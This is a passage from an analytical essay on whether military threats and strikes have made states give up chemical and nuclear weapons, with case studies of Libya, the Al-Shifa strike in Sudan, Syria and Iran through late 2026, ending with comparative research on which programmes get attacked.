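A third explanation gives more weight to years of negotiation. Martin Indyk, an American diplomat who joined secret talks with Libya in 1999, later said that the Libyans had already offered to give up their unconventional weapons. The Clinton administration chose to settle Lockerbie first. The offer is good evidence against the claim that the Iraq war alone changed Gaddafi's mind. But Libya kept buying centrifuge equipment after 1999, so he had not firmly decided to stop.

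Sanctions and the talks probably explain why Libya wanted a deal, while the Iraq war and the intercepted ship help explain why it gave up so much in 2003. American and British negotiators also assured Gaddafi that they wanted a change of policy, not of government. Earlier threats had come without that assurance, and Libya seems to have responded to those over Rabta by staging a fire at the plant.

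The assurance lasted a little over seven years. In March 2011, as Gaddafi's forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. Several of the governments that had welcomed his disarmament joined the air campaign, which helped the rebels win. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of security and then attacked it. In 2018 John Bolton, President Donald Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as the model for disarming North Korea. Trump then described the model as the destruction of Gaddafi's Libya, and said the same would probably happen to North Korea if it refused a deal. He had turned Bolton's example of rewarded compliance into a threat, and North Korea reacted angrily.

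The governments that intervened can reply that they feared a massacre and had never promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people. Libya's ageing mustard gas probably would not have stopped them. A nuclear bomb might have, but Libya was years from having one when it gave up the programme. These points matter less to a ruler deciding whether to disarm than to a historian. The ruler has to ask whether he will be safer without the weapons for the rest of his life, including in quarrels that have nothing to do with them, and no negotiator can bind later governments on that.

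Gaddafi had not fully kept his side of the bargain either. After the uprising, searchers found undeclared chemical agents and more advanced delivery systems at two sites, according to NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview*. By then, Libya had been a member of the Convention and open to its inspectors for seven years.

### The strike on Al-Shifa

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. On 20 August the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. President Clinton said the factory had links to Osama bin Laden's network and was involved in producing materials for chemical weapons (Karon 2000, *U.S. faces court action over Sudan bombing*). Sudan received no demand beforehand, so we can't learn anything about bargaining from the strike, but it does show that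 a government may attack a dual-use plant on weak evidence.

The main evidence was one soil sample that an agent had collected near the factory. American officials said it contained EMPTA, an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. They also said that EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use, that they knew of no products the factory sold, and that Sudanese soldiers guarded it. The Independent reported that journalists reached the ruins within hours and soon found facts inconsistent with the American account, including about who owned the factory.

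Chemists had several objections. Rouhi (1999) noted in *Analytical credibility* that officials disclosed little about the sample beyond saying that the agent had taken it two months before the attack and a laboratory had analysed it a month later. The body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention disputed the claim that EMPTA had no commercial use, according to a New York Times report cited by WSWS (1998), a socialist news site. Thomas Tullius, an American chemist who led tests for the factory's owner, later took samples from 13 places at the plant, including an intact septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole site. WSWS (1999) reports that several laboratories found neither EMPTA nor the substance it breaks down into.

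Those tests do not prove that the factory had never handled EMPTA, but the tank was a likely place for traces to remain. Some evidence does support the American case. Jamal al-Fadl, a former member of al-Qaeda, testified in an American court that the group had worked on chemical weapons in Khartoum. His testimony, which The New York Review of Books calls partial but striking corroboration, supports the claim that such work took place in the city, but it is much weaker evidence that the work took place at Al-Shifa.

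Sudan asked the Security Council for an open investigation, which might have settled the matter. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States opposed the investigation and refused to let an independent laboratory test the soil. American officials later acknowledged that their evidence was less solid than they had first suggested.

The missiles killed one employee and wounded eleven, according to the encyclopedia entry *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory*. The plant had employed more than 300 people. It was the largest drug factory in Khartoum and made medicines for people and livestock. Nobody has counted how many Sudanese died for lack of them. Werner Daum, Germany's ambassador at the time, later called several tens of thousands of deaths "a reasonable guess", but he published no calculation to support it, and Sudan could replace some of the drugs with imports. Bombing a plant that makes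 civilian goods deprives people of those goods even if it also makes weapons, so Sudan would have lost the same medicines if the American accusation had been correct.

Human Rights Watch (1998) asked the United States to compensate the victims, but the United States has not done so. In 1999 it released the factory owner's bank accounts, which it had frozen after the attack. In 2010 an American appeals court dismissed the factory's lawsuit, ruling that judges could not review the president's decision to strike.

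### Syria gives up its declared weapons

Nobody doubted that Syria had chemical weapons, since its government had admitted having them in July 2012. The following month President Barack Obama said that using or moving them would cross a "red line". On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus, and Obama prepared to strike Syria.

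Political support for the threat then began to weaken. On 29 August the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against a government motion that opened the way to military action, and Britain dropped out. Two days later Obama announced that he had decided to attack but would first ask Congress for approval. A Senate committee approved the request by 10 votes to 7, but counts by news organisations suggested that the House of Representatives would probably reject it.

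On 9 September a reporter asked John Kerry, the secretary of state, whether President Bashar al-Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but would not. Within hours Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, urged Syria to put the weapons under international control. Obama and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had already discussed the idea. Syria accepted, and Congress never voted on the strike.

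Kerry and Lavrov agreed on a framework in Geneva on 14 September. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. The framework gave it a week to list its weapons and until mid-2014 to eliminate them. A Security Council resolution made the plan binding, but any penalty for breaking it would need another resolution, which Russia could veto. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Shipments ran months late, and the last left the country on 23 June 2014. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, has confirmed the destruction of those chemicals and of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

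Assad therefore made a large concession to a threat that Obama might well have been unable to carry out. Obama does not seem to have been bluffing at first, since he had ordered preparations and expected to attack. But by 9 September nobody, including Obama, could be sure what would happen if Congress voted against a strike.

The earlier threshold calculation suggests why that may have been enough. Assad was fighting a civil war in which American strikes might have tipped the balance. Suppose he valued the declared chemicals at 5 and the harm from a strike at 45. He should then have given them up if he thought a strike even 10 per cent likely and trusted the assurance. The assurance was fairly easy to trust because Obama had said he did not aim to overthrow him, and the plan needed Assad's government in place to carry it out. Israel, by contrast, had offered him no terms before destroying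 his reactor at Al Kibar six years earlier.

The threat may have worked mainly by influencing Russia, which wanted to prevent another American attack on a friendly government. Assad depended on Russian support. A target without such a patron might have waited for Congress to vote.

The threat also led Assad to give up chemical weapons that a strike would not have destroyed. American planners meant to avoid the chemical stocks, because bombing them could have released the gas. After a raid, Assad would have kept most of his arsenal and had a reason to hide it better.

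### The weapons Syria kept

Syria did not give up all of its chemical weapons under the 2013 deal. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired cruise missiles at the air base the aircraft had flown from. A year later government forces used chlorine in Douma, near Damascus, and American, British and French forces struck three sites that they linked to the chemical weapons programme. The deal was particularly weak on chlorine. Countries use it to purify water, so the Convention bans it only as a weapon, and inspectors could not simply take it away.

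The 2017 strike failed to end chemical attacks. Investigators have confirmed no sarin attack after Khan Shaykhun, which might be a sign of partial deterrence, but by late 2018 Assad had won back most of the large cities and had less need of such weapons. The strikes did not make Syria more honest with inspectors either. In 2020 the OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had, and Syria did nothing.

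Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors search. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. In May 2026 its team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered* reports that Syrian and OPCW teams located more than 70 in all, along with ingredients for a nerve agent. Army Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) reports that the bombs are the type used at Khan Shaykhun and the rockets are the type used at Ghouta. Some may therefore predate the 2013 declaration, although Syria could also have made them later.

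In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first declared chemical weapons they had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014, according to the Syrian state news agency report *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). In early November they found what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

The 2013 threat led to the removal of a very large stock of chemical weapons but did not disarm Syria, and in 11 years under Assad inspectors could not establish how much was left. After Assad fell, Israel bombed the remaining chemical sites it knew of to keep the weapons from extremists. Mohamad Katoub, the new government's ambassador to the OPCW, says those strikes have made the remnants harder to trace. He told Flatoff (2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*) that he does not expect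 Syria's declaration ever to be completely accurate.

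## Iran, from the first threats to the wars of 2025 and 2026

For about two decades the United States and Israel threatened to bomb Iran's nuclear plants but did not openly do so. Iran kept building, but in 2015 it accepted strict limits in exchange for sanctions relief, and it observed them for a year after the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026, both times while the United States and Iran were in talks. By December 2026 inspectors had not seen Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium for a year and a half.

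### Natanz and two failed agreements

Iran ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and maintains that the treaty entitles it to enrich uranium for peaceful use. In August 2002 an exile opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replied that its safeguards agreement, as it then stood, required it to declare a plant only six months before nuclear material went in. That was a fair reading of the rule, but inspectors soon learned that Iran had also clearly breached the agreement by hiding enrichment research for 18 years.

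From March 2003, American troops were fighting on both sides of Iran, in Iraq and Afghanistan. Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports that American intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe Iran halted its work on a warhead that year, although Israel and some experts think it secretly kept key parts. Pauly attributes this partial concession to a severe threat without an assurance. Iran did not give up enrichment.

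Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, blames vague wording for the failure of Iran's 2003 and 2004 agreements with France, Germany and Britain. In 2003 Iran told the three countries that it would suspend all enrichment. Iran thought it could still make centrifuge parts and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, but the Europeans disagreed, and the deal collapsed in less than a year. In 2004 Iran suspended enrichment again and promised to negotiate "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful. The Europeans thought only a permanent end to enrichment would count, but Iran refused, and the deal collapsed in 2005.

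The wording probably hid the disagreement more than it caused it. In March 2005 Iran proposed to start with about 3,000 centrifuges under inspection, but the Europeans, backed by the United States, wanted it to have none. Better drafting would have exposed this disagreement sooner but would not have resolved it. Iran resumed enrichment early in 2006, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

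### Threats, sabotage and a red line

American presidents said throughout these years that all options were on the table. The threat became much less credible in December 2007, when the US intelligence agencies published a finding that Iran had stopped its weapons work four years earlier. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that this tied his hands, since he could hardly bomb a weapons programme that his own agencies said had halted. The New York Times reported that in 2008 he turned down an Israeli request for bombs that could reach buried targets and told the Israelis about covert sabotage instead.

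The best-known tool of that sabotage was Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It got into the control systems at Natanz and made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. American officials later told The New York Times that the United States and Israel had built it together, partly to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran. Neither government has formally admitted this. Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the time of the attack, but its total output of enriched uranium kept rising through 2010. Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's program range from a few months to two years.

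A state that attacks secretly with a computer worm makes no demand and offers no assurance, so the attack cannot pressure anyone into an agreement. At most, Stuxnet gave sanctions more time to take effect. It also gave Iran a reason to build up its own hackers, whom American prosecutors later accused of attacking dozens of US financial institutions from 2011 to 2013.

Iran had meanwhile built a second, smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. The United States, Britain and France exposed it in September 2009. Iran told the IAEA that it had chosen the site because of the threats of attack. If so, the threats helped lead Iran to build the plant that Israel later found hardest to destroy.

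The threats were loudest in 2012. In March President Barack Obama told an interviewer that he did not bluff. In September the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. The line meant that Iran must not accumulate enough uranium enriched to 20 per cent to make one weapon after further enrichment. Iran kept producing this uranium but turned some of it into reactor fuel, which kept the remaining stockpile below the limit that analysts thought Netanyahu meant.

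This is the best evidence from these years that a threat of force restrained Iran. Netanyahu's line was clear, and Iran could stay behind it without admitting that it was giving way. The demand was also modest, since Iran had a use for the reactor fuel and kept installing centrifuges, which the line did not cover.

### The 2015 deal

Iran reached an interim agreement in November 2013 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Its commitments included diluting half of its uranium enriched to 20 per cent and converting the rest to oxide. The Washington Institute's *What the Next Iran Deal Can Learn from the JPOA* (2026) praises the agreement's deliberately limited and carefully specific terms. On 14 July 2015 the same governments concluded the full agreement, the 159-page Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action.

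The 2015 nuclear deal aimed mainly to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time a state would need to reach the forbidden capability after deciding to break the limits. The negotiators counted only the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, not the further months needed to build the weapon.

| | Before the negotiations | Under the 2015 deal | Duration of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 20 per cent | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
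| Stock of low-enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuges | about 19,000 installed | 5,060 enriching | 10 years |
| Fordow | enriching to 20 per cent | no enrichment | 15 years |
| Breakout time | 2 to 3 months | at least a year | about 10 years |

Iran also agreed to redesign its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have made plutonium, and to remove the reactor's core. Inspectors could monitor the enrichment plants continuously. Iran could delay a requested visit to an undeclared site for at most 24 days before it was in breach. In return, the other parties promised to lift the nuclear sanctions, but any one of them could restore the UN sanctions through a mechanism called snapback, which Russia and China could not veto.

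Iran had to scale back its nuclear programme before the main sanctions were lifted. By January 2016 it had shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, and the sanctions ended once the IAEA had confirmed this.

### What produced the deal

Pressure alone had not stopped the programme. In the spring of 2006, Iran was running a single chain of 164 centrifuges. Seven years later, after six Security Council resolutions and many warnings, it had about 19,000.

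The sanctions that seem to have made a difference came in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States penalised banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half, and its currency collapsed. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted. American and Iranian officials had already begun secret talks in Oman, where in March 2013 the Americans indicated that they could accept some enrichment on Iranian soil. The Europeans had refused this in 2005, and nothing in Iran's behaviour since then suggests that it would have signed a deal without this concession.

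The timing does not fit an explanation based mainly on military threats. In September 2013 Obama held back from striking Syria, and many people in Washington and Jerusalem concluded that he would not strike Iran either. If fear of bombing had brought Iran into negotiations, Iran should then have become less willing to compromise, but it signed the interim deal two months later. This fits Pauly's finding that concessions follow assurance more closely than threats, although a single case is weak evidence.

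Israel's threats may have mattered more for their effect on third parties than for their effect on Iran. European governments that did not want to lose Iranian oil wanted a war in the Gulf even less, and an embargo looked like a way to avoid one. On this account, the threats helped to produce the sanctions, which, together with the American concession on enrichment, produced the deal.

The terms also resemble the late bargains in Bas and Coe's model, in which the other side must concede more than in early ones. In 2005 the Europeans could perhaps have reached a deal that left Iran with 3,000 centrifuges, whereas the 2015 deal left it with 5,060.

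### The American withdrawal and Iran's expansion

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018. Acton notes that three months earlier, Trump's director of national intelligence had publicly assessed that Iran was complying. Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. His administration restored the sanctions and attached 12 demands to them, including an end to all enrichment and a withdrawal from Syria. Iran could no longer get sanctions relief through nuclear concessions alone, a problem Pauly describes as arising when the same punishment is used to enforce many demands.

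Iran stayed within the limits for a year and then broke them one step at a time, like Schelling's child wading into the water. It enriched uranium beyond the 3.67 per cent limit in July 2019 and returned to 20 per cent in January 2021. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 per cent. Bombs generally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and nearly all the work needed to reach that level is done by 60 per cent. In 2024 American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

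Covert attacks seem to have sped up the expansion of Iran's nuclear programme. In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Israel regarded as the head of the weapons effort. Iran's parliament then passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent and cutting back inspections. But Iran was already expanding the programme to gain leverage over sanctions, so the attacks may have affected only the timing.

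By the end of 2024 an open attack on Iran had become much less risky for Israel. Its army had crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets Iran had counted on to deter a raid, and its aircraft had destroyed much of Iran's air defence. This lower risk also made any Israeli promise of restraint harder to trust.

### The attack of June 2025

In March 2025 Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, proposing talks and setting a two-month deadline. Later that month he said there would be bombing if Iran made no deal. Talks began in Oman on 12 April.

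The United States was less clear about what Iran had to do to avoid the bombing. On 14 April the American negotiator, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran could keep enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent, but the next day he said it must eliminate enrichment. The second position prevailed, and Khamenei rejected it in June.

On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, for the first time in almost 20 years. The same day Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran that day. American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet again on 15 June.

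Trump pointed out that 13 June was day 61 of a 60-day ultimatum. On that view, Iran received a demand and a deadline, let the deadline pass, and suffered the consequences Washington had warned of. But a target can reasonably take the scheduling of further talks as a sign that it still has time. Iran's leaders concluded that the talks had been cover for a surprise attack. China's leaders had feared the same of talks with Moscow in 1969.

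Israel killed senior commanders and more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, using its largest bunker-busting bombs on the buried halls. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

### What the bombing did to the programme

Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" the enrichment plants. Two days later the press obtained an early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) reported that the agency estimated the delay at "a few months", and quoted an official who called damage to critical infrastructure at Fordow "limited". The director of the CIA replied that Iran would need years to rebuild several key sites. In July the Pentagon put the setback at up to two years.

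These estimates conflict partly because they measure different things. Rebuilding a ruined enrichment plant would take Iran years, but making one bomb from uranium it has already enriched to 60 per cent might require only a small hidden workshop and some surviving centrifuges. According to Ynetnews, American agencies thought before the attack that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards that it would need nine months to a year. The midpoints of these ranges imply that the bombing delayed a bomb by about six months.

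The 2015 deal had lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb by more. Its one-year breakout time covered only producing enough uranium for a bomb, so finishing the weapon would have taken longer, and inspectors would have been there to see Iran start. But the deal's limits were temporary, and those on centrifuges would have begun to lapse in January 2026.

The biggest uncertainty is the fate of Iran's enriched uranium. When the bombing began, Iran had some 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which the IAEA considers enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency thought about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution*, reported a year later that much of the highly enriched stock had probably survived, but that Iran had still not told the agency what had happened to it.

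The intelligence estimates may understate the damage, for two reasons. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, says that without air defences Iran could not protect a rush to a bomb. David Albright, a former inspector, told Ynetnews that killing scientists destroys practical know-how even if it can't destroy knowledge. Both points are sensible, but Rubio's depends on somebody noticing the rush, which had become harder.

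### Inspectors and UN sanctions

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iran's enrichment plants regularly and knew the size of its enriched uranium stock almost to the kilogram. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors back into the Bushehr power station and some other undamaged sites, but never into the plants that Israel and the United States had bombed.

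On 28 August Britain, France and Germany turned to their remaining means of pressure and began the snapback process, which would restore UN sanctions. They offered to postpone it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps towards inspections. The Europeans thought the steps inadequate, and the sanctions returned on 27–28 September. Russia and China called their return invalid. In November, after the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium, Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. The European threat had little effect on Iran, perhaps because Iran had already lost most of its sanctions relief in 2018.

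In the autumn quarter of 2026, inspectors visited only Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Reuters reported that the IAEA acknowledged in a report of 13 November 2026 that it still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant that inspectors had been due to visit on 13 June 2025 was, or whether it held nuclear material. The agency also noted regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) infers that the agency fears Iran may be moving uranium towards the new plant.

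Iran and the Western governments disagree about who is to blame for the lack of inspections. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), an article by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answer that no technical obstacle now prevents inspections and that Iran is "stonewalling". Iran is probably breaking its safeguards agreement, which makes no exception for bombed sites. But it also has an obvious military reason to refuse, because inspectors who find the uranium would show Israel and the United States where to strike. Saddam had similarly worried that inspectors would reveal his own location.

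### The war of 2026

The United States and Iran were negotiating again in early 2026 when American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February. The opening strikes killed Khamenei and many other senior officials, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and targets in the Gulf states, including data centres. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed.

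Stopping an Iranian bomb was one of the stated aims of the war, but American aircraft mostly attacked conventional forces, leaders and arms factories. Israel hit some nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant in March. By May American intelligence had not changed its estimate that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. Eric Brewer, who once led American assessments of the Iranian programme, told Ynetnews that the remaining uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs. Officials considered sending soldiers into the Isfahan tunnels to fetch it.

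Pakistan helped arrange a truce, which Ynetnews dates to 7 April and the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) dates to 8 April. On 14 June Pakistan's prime minister announced a peace agreement. On 17 June Trump signed it at Versailles and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed it in Tehran, though Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) gives the date as 18 June. Time zones may explain both differences.

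### The June memorandum

Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) reproduces all 14 paragraphs of the text. Both countries and their allies declared the war over and promised not to use or threaten force against each other. They gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final deal, with the option to extend.

Iran repeated that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. It agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision, with the method and schedule still to be settled. It would keep its nuclear programme as it was until the final deal. The two sides left the future of enrichment for discussion. Iran also agreed to let merchant ships through the strait without charge for 60 days.

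The United States promised much more, and sooner. It would begin lifting its naval blockade at once, issue waivers for Iranian oil exports and make frozen Iranian money available. It would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces during the talks. It would work with regional partners to plan at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction, and under the final deal it would end all sanctions and withdraw its forces from around Iran. Under paragraph 13, negotiations on the final deal would start only after the ceasefire, the shipping arrangements, the waivers and the release of funds had begun.

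American officials were more cautious. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), they said the memorandum would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, which is true of the first stage. Another official told reporters that Washington had "a dial" for matching relief to Iran's behaviour, The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026) reported. But paragraph 10 of the memorandum requires the oil waivers immediately, with signature as the only condition.

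*Reversal of Fortunes* (2026), published by JINSA, a Washington institute that favours a hard line on Iran, criticised the US promise not to threaten force. The promise apparently applied whether or not Iran ever accepted a satisfactory nuclear deal, so the United States would be negotiating without its main source of pressure. The logic is sound, but in practice the promise restrained Washington for about two weeks.

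Acton worried more about what the text left undefined. Iran had promised to keep the "status quo", and he asked whether it could dig out buried uranium and call the work environmental protection. Washington would say no, but Iran might well try. Sim (2026) noted in *The US and Iran publish their official agreement* that Israel said it was not bound by the agreement, although the text was purportedly written on behalf of both sides' allies.

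### Renewed fighting and stalled talks

At the end of June the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and bombed Iran in retaliation. Negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July. *U.S.–Iran MOU Deadline Expires* (Berger, 2026) reports that Iran accused the United States of having already broken the agreement by opening a shipping lane outside Iranian control. Iran attacked ships that used the lane, and the American bombing grew heavy again in late July.

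The 60 days ran out on 17 August. Al Arabiya, a Saudi outlet, reported that the two governments had agreed to an extension. Iran's foreign ministry contradicted this and said that no negotiations had begun. The earlier talks in Doha were about carrying out the memorandum, and under paragraph 13 negotiations on a final deal could not begin until that was under way.

Signals in the autumn were contradictory. Vice-President JD Vance wrote to Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, to propose direct talks. On 31 October Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the letter positive but saw no need to meet. After the Republicans lost the midterm elections, Vance wrote, "The reason we lost is the war." On 9 November *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) described quiet diplomacy that might avert another major conflict.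 Three days later Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities.

Trump also wrote that "we've got their Strait". According to Xinhua, an Iranian naval commander said on 5 December that the strait was closed and that only five or six ships a day were getting through, compared with more than 3,600 a month, or about 120 a day, before the war. The United States was enforcing its blockade of Iranian ports, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring.

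The talks had stalled as of 7 December. On 6 December, Araghchi told Qatari television that Iran had never left the negotiating table and that the Americans had bombed it, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). He asked the United States either to meet Iran's seven demands or to take steps to build enough trust to discuss them, and said that Iran was ready for war or diplomacy (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026)).

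### Whether bombing brought concessions

Those who think force worked can point to the June memorandum, in which Iran agreed to dilute the uranium that had brought it within weeks of bomb material. Trump said the document achieved "everything we set out to accomplish". The strikes had also ended known enrichment, which no agreement since 2005 had done. Even the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), which calls both attacks illegal, accepts that the 2025 attacks set the programme back.

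The memorandum is weaker evidence than it first appears. Dilution was not a new concession, since Iran had agreed to it in 2013 for part of its 20 per cent uranium without being bombed. Iran gave up little by freezing the programme when its known enrichment plants were in ruins. It agreed only to discuss enrichment itself, the issue on which the 2025 talks had stalled.

The order of the steps had also reversed. Under the 2015 deal, Iran dismantled equipment and shipped out uranium before it got the main sanctions relief. In 2026 the United States had to start delivering its concessions before the nuclear talks could open. Small Wars Journal wrote, "What the United States gives, it gives now", while Iran mostly promised to negotiate. The likely reason is that the war had given Iran a hold over the world's oil supply through the Strait of Hormuz. Washington's main immediate gain was the reopening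 of the strait, which had been open before the United States attacked.

The specialists on Arms Control Wonk's *MOU 404* (2026) thought that more fighting would not have changed the memorandum's text at all, which counts against any claim that Trump stopped too soon. Doha Institute's *The Islamabad Memorandum* similarly argues that both governments settled because they expected no decisive gains from further fighting. The bombing in July partly supports this view. In August Iran demanded war reparations, an end to the blockade and sanctions, and an American military withdrawal from the area, terms that Berger judged firmer than those of June. In December, however, Araghchi said Iran's demands were those in the memorandum, so it is uncertain how far Iran's position has hardened.

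### Whether bombing gave Iran more reason to build a bomb

Iran has twice been attacked during negotiations, and the second attack killed its head of state, Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Whether or not he was sincere, he had the most authority to uphold that ruling. Iran's missiles and allied militias failed to deter either attack, and its government could easily decide that only a nuclear weapon would deter another.

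The attacks also damaged whatever trust Iran had in American assurances. Iran had not accepted the American demand in June 2025, so a defender of the strikes can say that compliance would have kept it safe. The 2018 withdrawal is the clearer breach, because Iran was complying with the deal at the time. Together, the three events make it hard for any Iranian leader to argue that a deal brings safety. With the figures used earlier (G = 10, L = 30), a target that sees a 60 per cent chance of attack even if it complies should give way only if it thinks defiance would raise that chance to at least 70 per cent.

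None of this proves that Iran has decided to build a weapon. It has repeated in writing that it will not, and in June 2026 the Arms Control Association did not consider the programme an imminent threat. Iran may also fear that rushing to build a bomb would bring the next attack, which is the fear that preventive threats are meant to create. Before June 2025, inspectors at the declared plants could probably have detected such a rush, but foreign governments must now rely on satellites and spies. In Debs and Monteiro's model, such a poor signal can lead to attacks based on mistaken evidence.

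Iran remains a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its lawmakers began preparing a bill to leave in June 2025, but the government has not given the three months' notice that the treaty requires. Membership did not stop Israel and the United States from bombing its plants, which were under safeguards. A 1990 IAEA resolution had called on the Security Council to act immediately in such a case, but the Council, where the United States has a veto, took no action. Membership still supports Iran's claim to a right to enrich, and leaving would look like a decision to build a bomb and might bring on another war. A government that meant to build a bomb in secret might also prefer to stay, as Jafar advised Saddam to do in 1981.

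## What threats and strikes achieved across the cases

Iran's history can support several views of what bombing achieves, depending on where the account ends. Political scientists have therefore compared many strikes and threats. The samples are still small, and governments don't pick their targets at random, so the results are easy to misread.

### Which programmes other states attack

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began compiling their list of actual and seriously considered attacks on nuclear programmes after Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007. Some of the cases are obscure. Fuhrmann reports that Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1967 crisis, and that in the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African nuclear plant.

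The perceived threat from a programme influenced attackers more than the prospect of retaliation did, and Fuhrmann and Kreps found that international condemnation did not generally deter them either. A programme seemed more threatening when the two countries had a history of violent conflict or when the target had an authoritarian government.

Past fighting matters because a government that has fought another country can imagine that country using a nuclear weapon to settle the same quarrel. Israel had fought both Iraq and Syria before it bombed their nuclear facilities. It did not attack Algeria, which may also have wanted nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because the two countries had not fought a major war.

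The finding about authoritarian governments is harder to interpret. No democracy without nuclear weapons has had its facilities bombed, although Australia, Britain, France and India all built or considered building a bomb. Fuhrmann attributes this to attackers' fear of rulers whom no court or legislature can restrain. But three of those four democracies were allies of the United States, which was very unlikely to bomb them whatever their form of government.

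*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) argued that an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage suggested, because Iran had no history of open war with Israel or the United States. The attack came 13 years later. By then Israeli aircraft had destroyed much of Iran's air defence, so the forecast may have failed because Israel and Iran had since fought openly, which would be consistent with the paper's theory.

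### How much delay a strike buys

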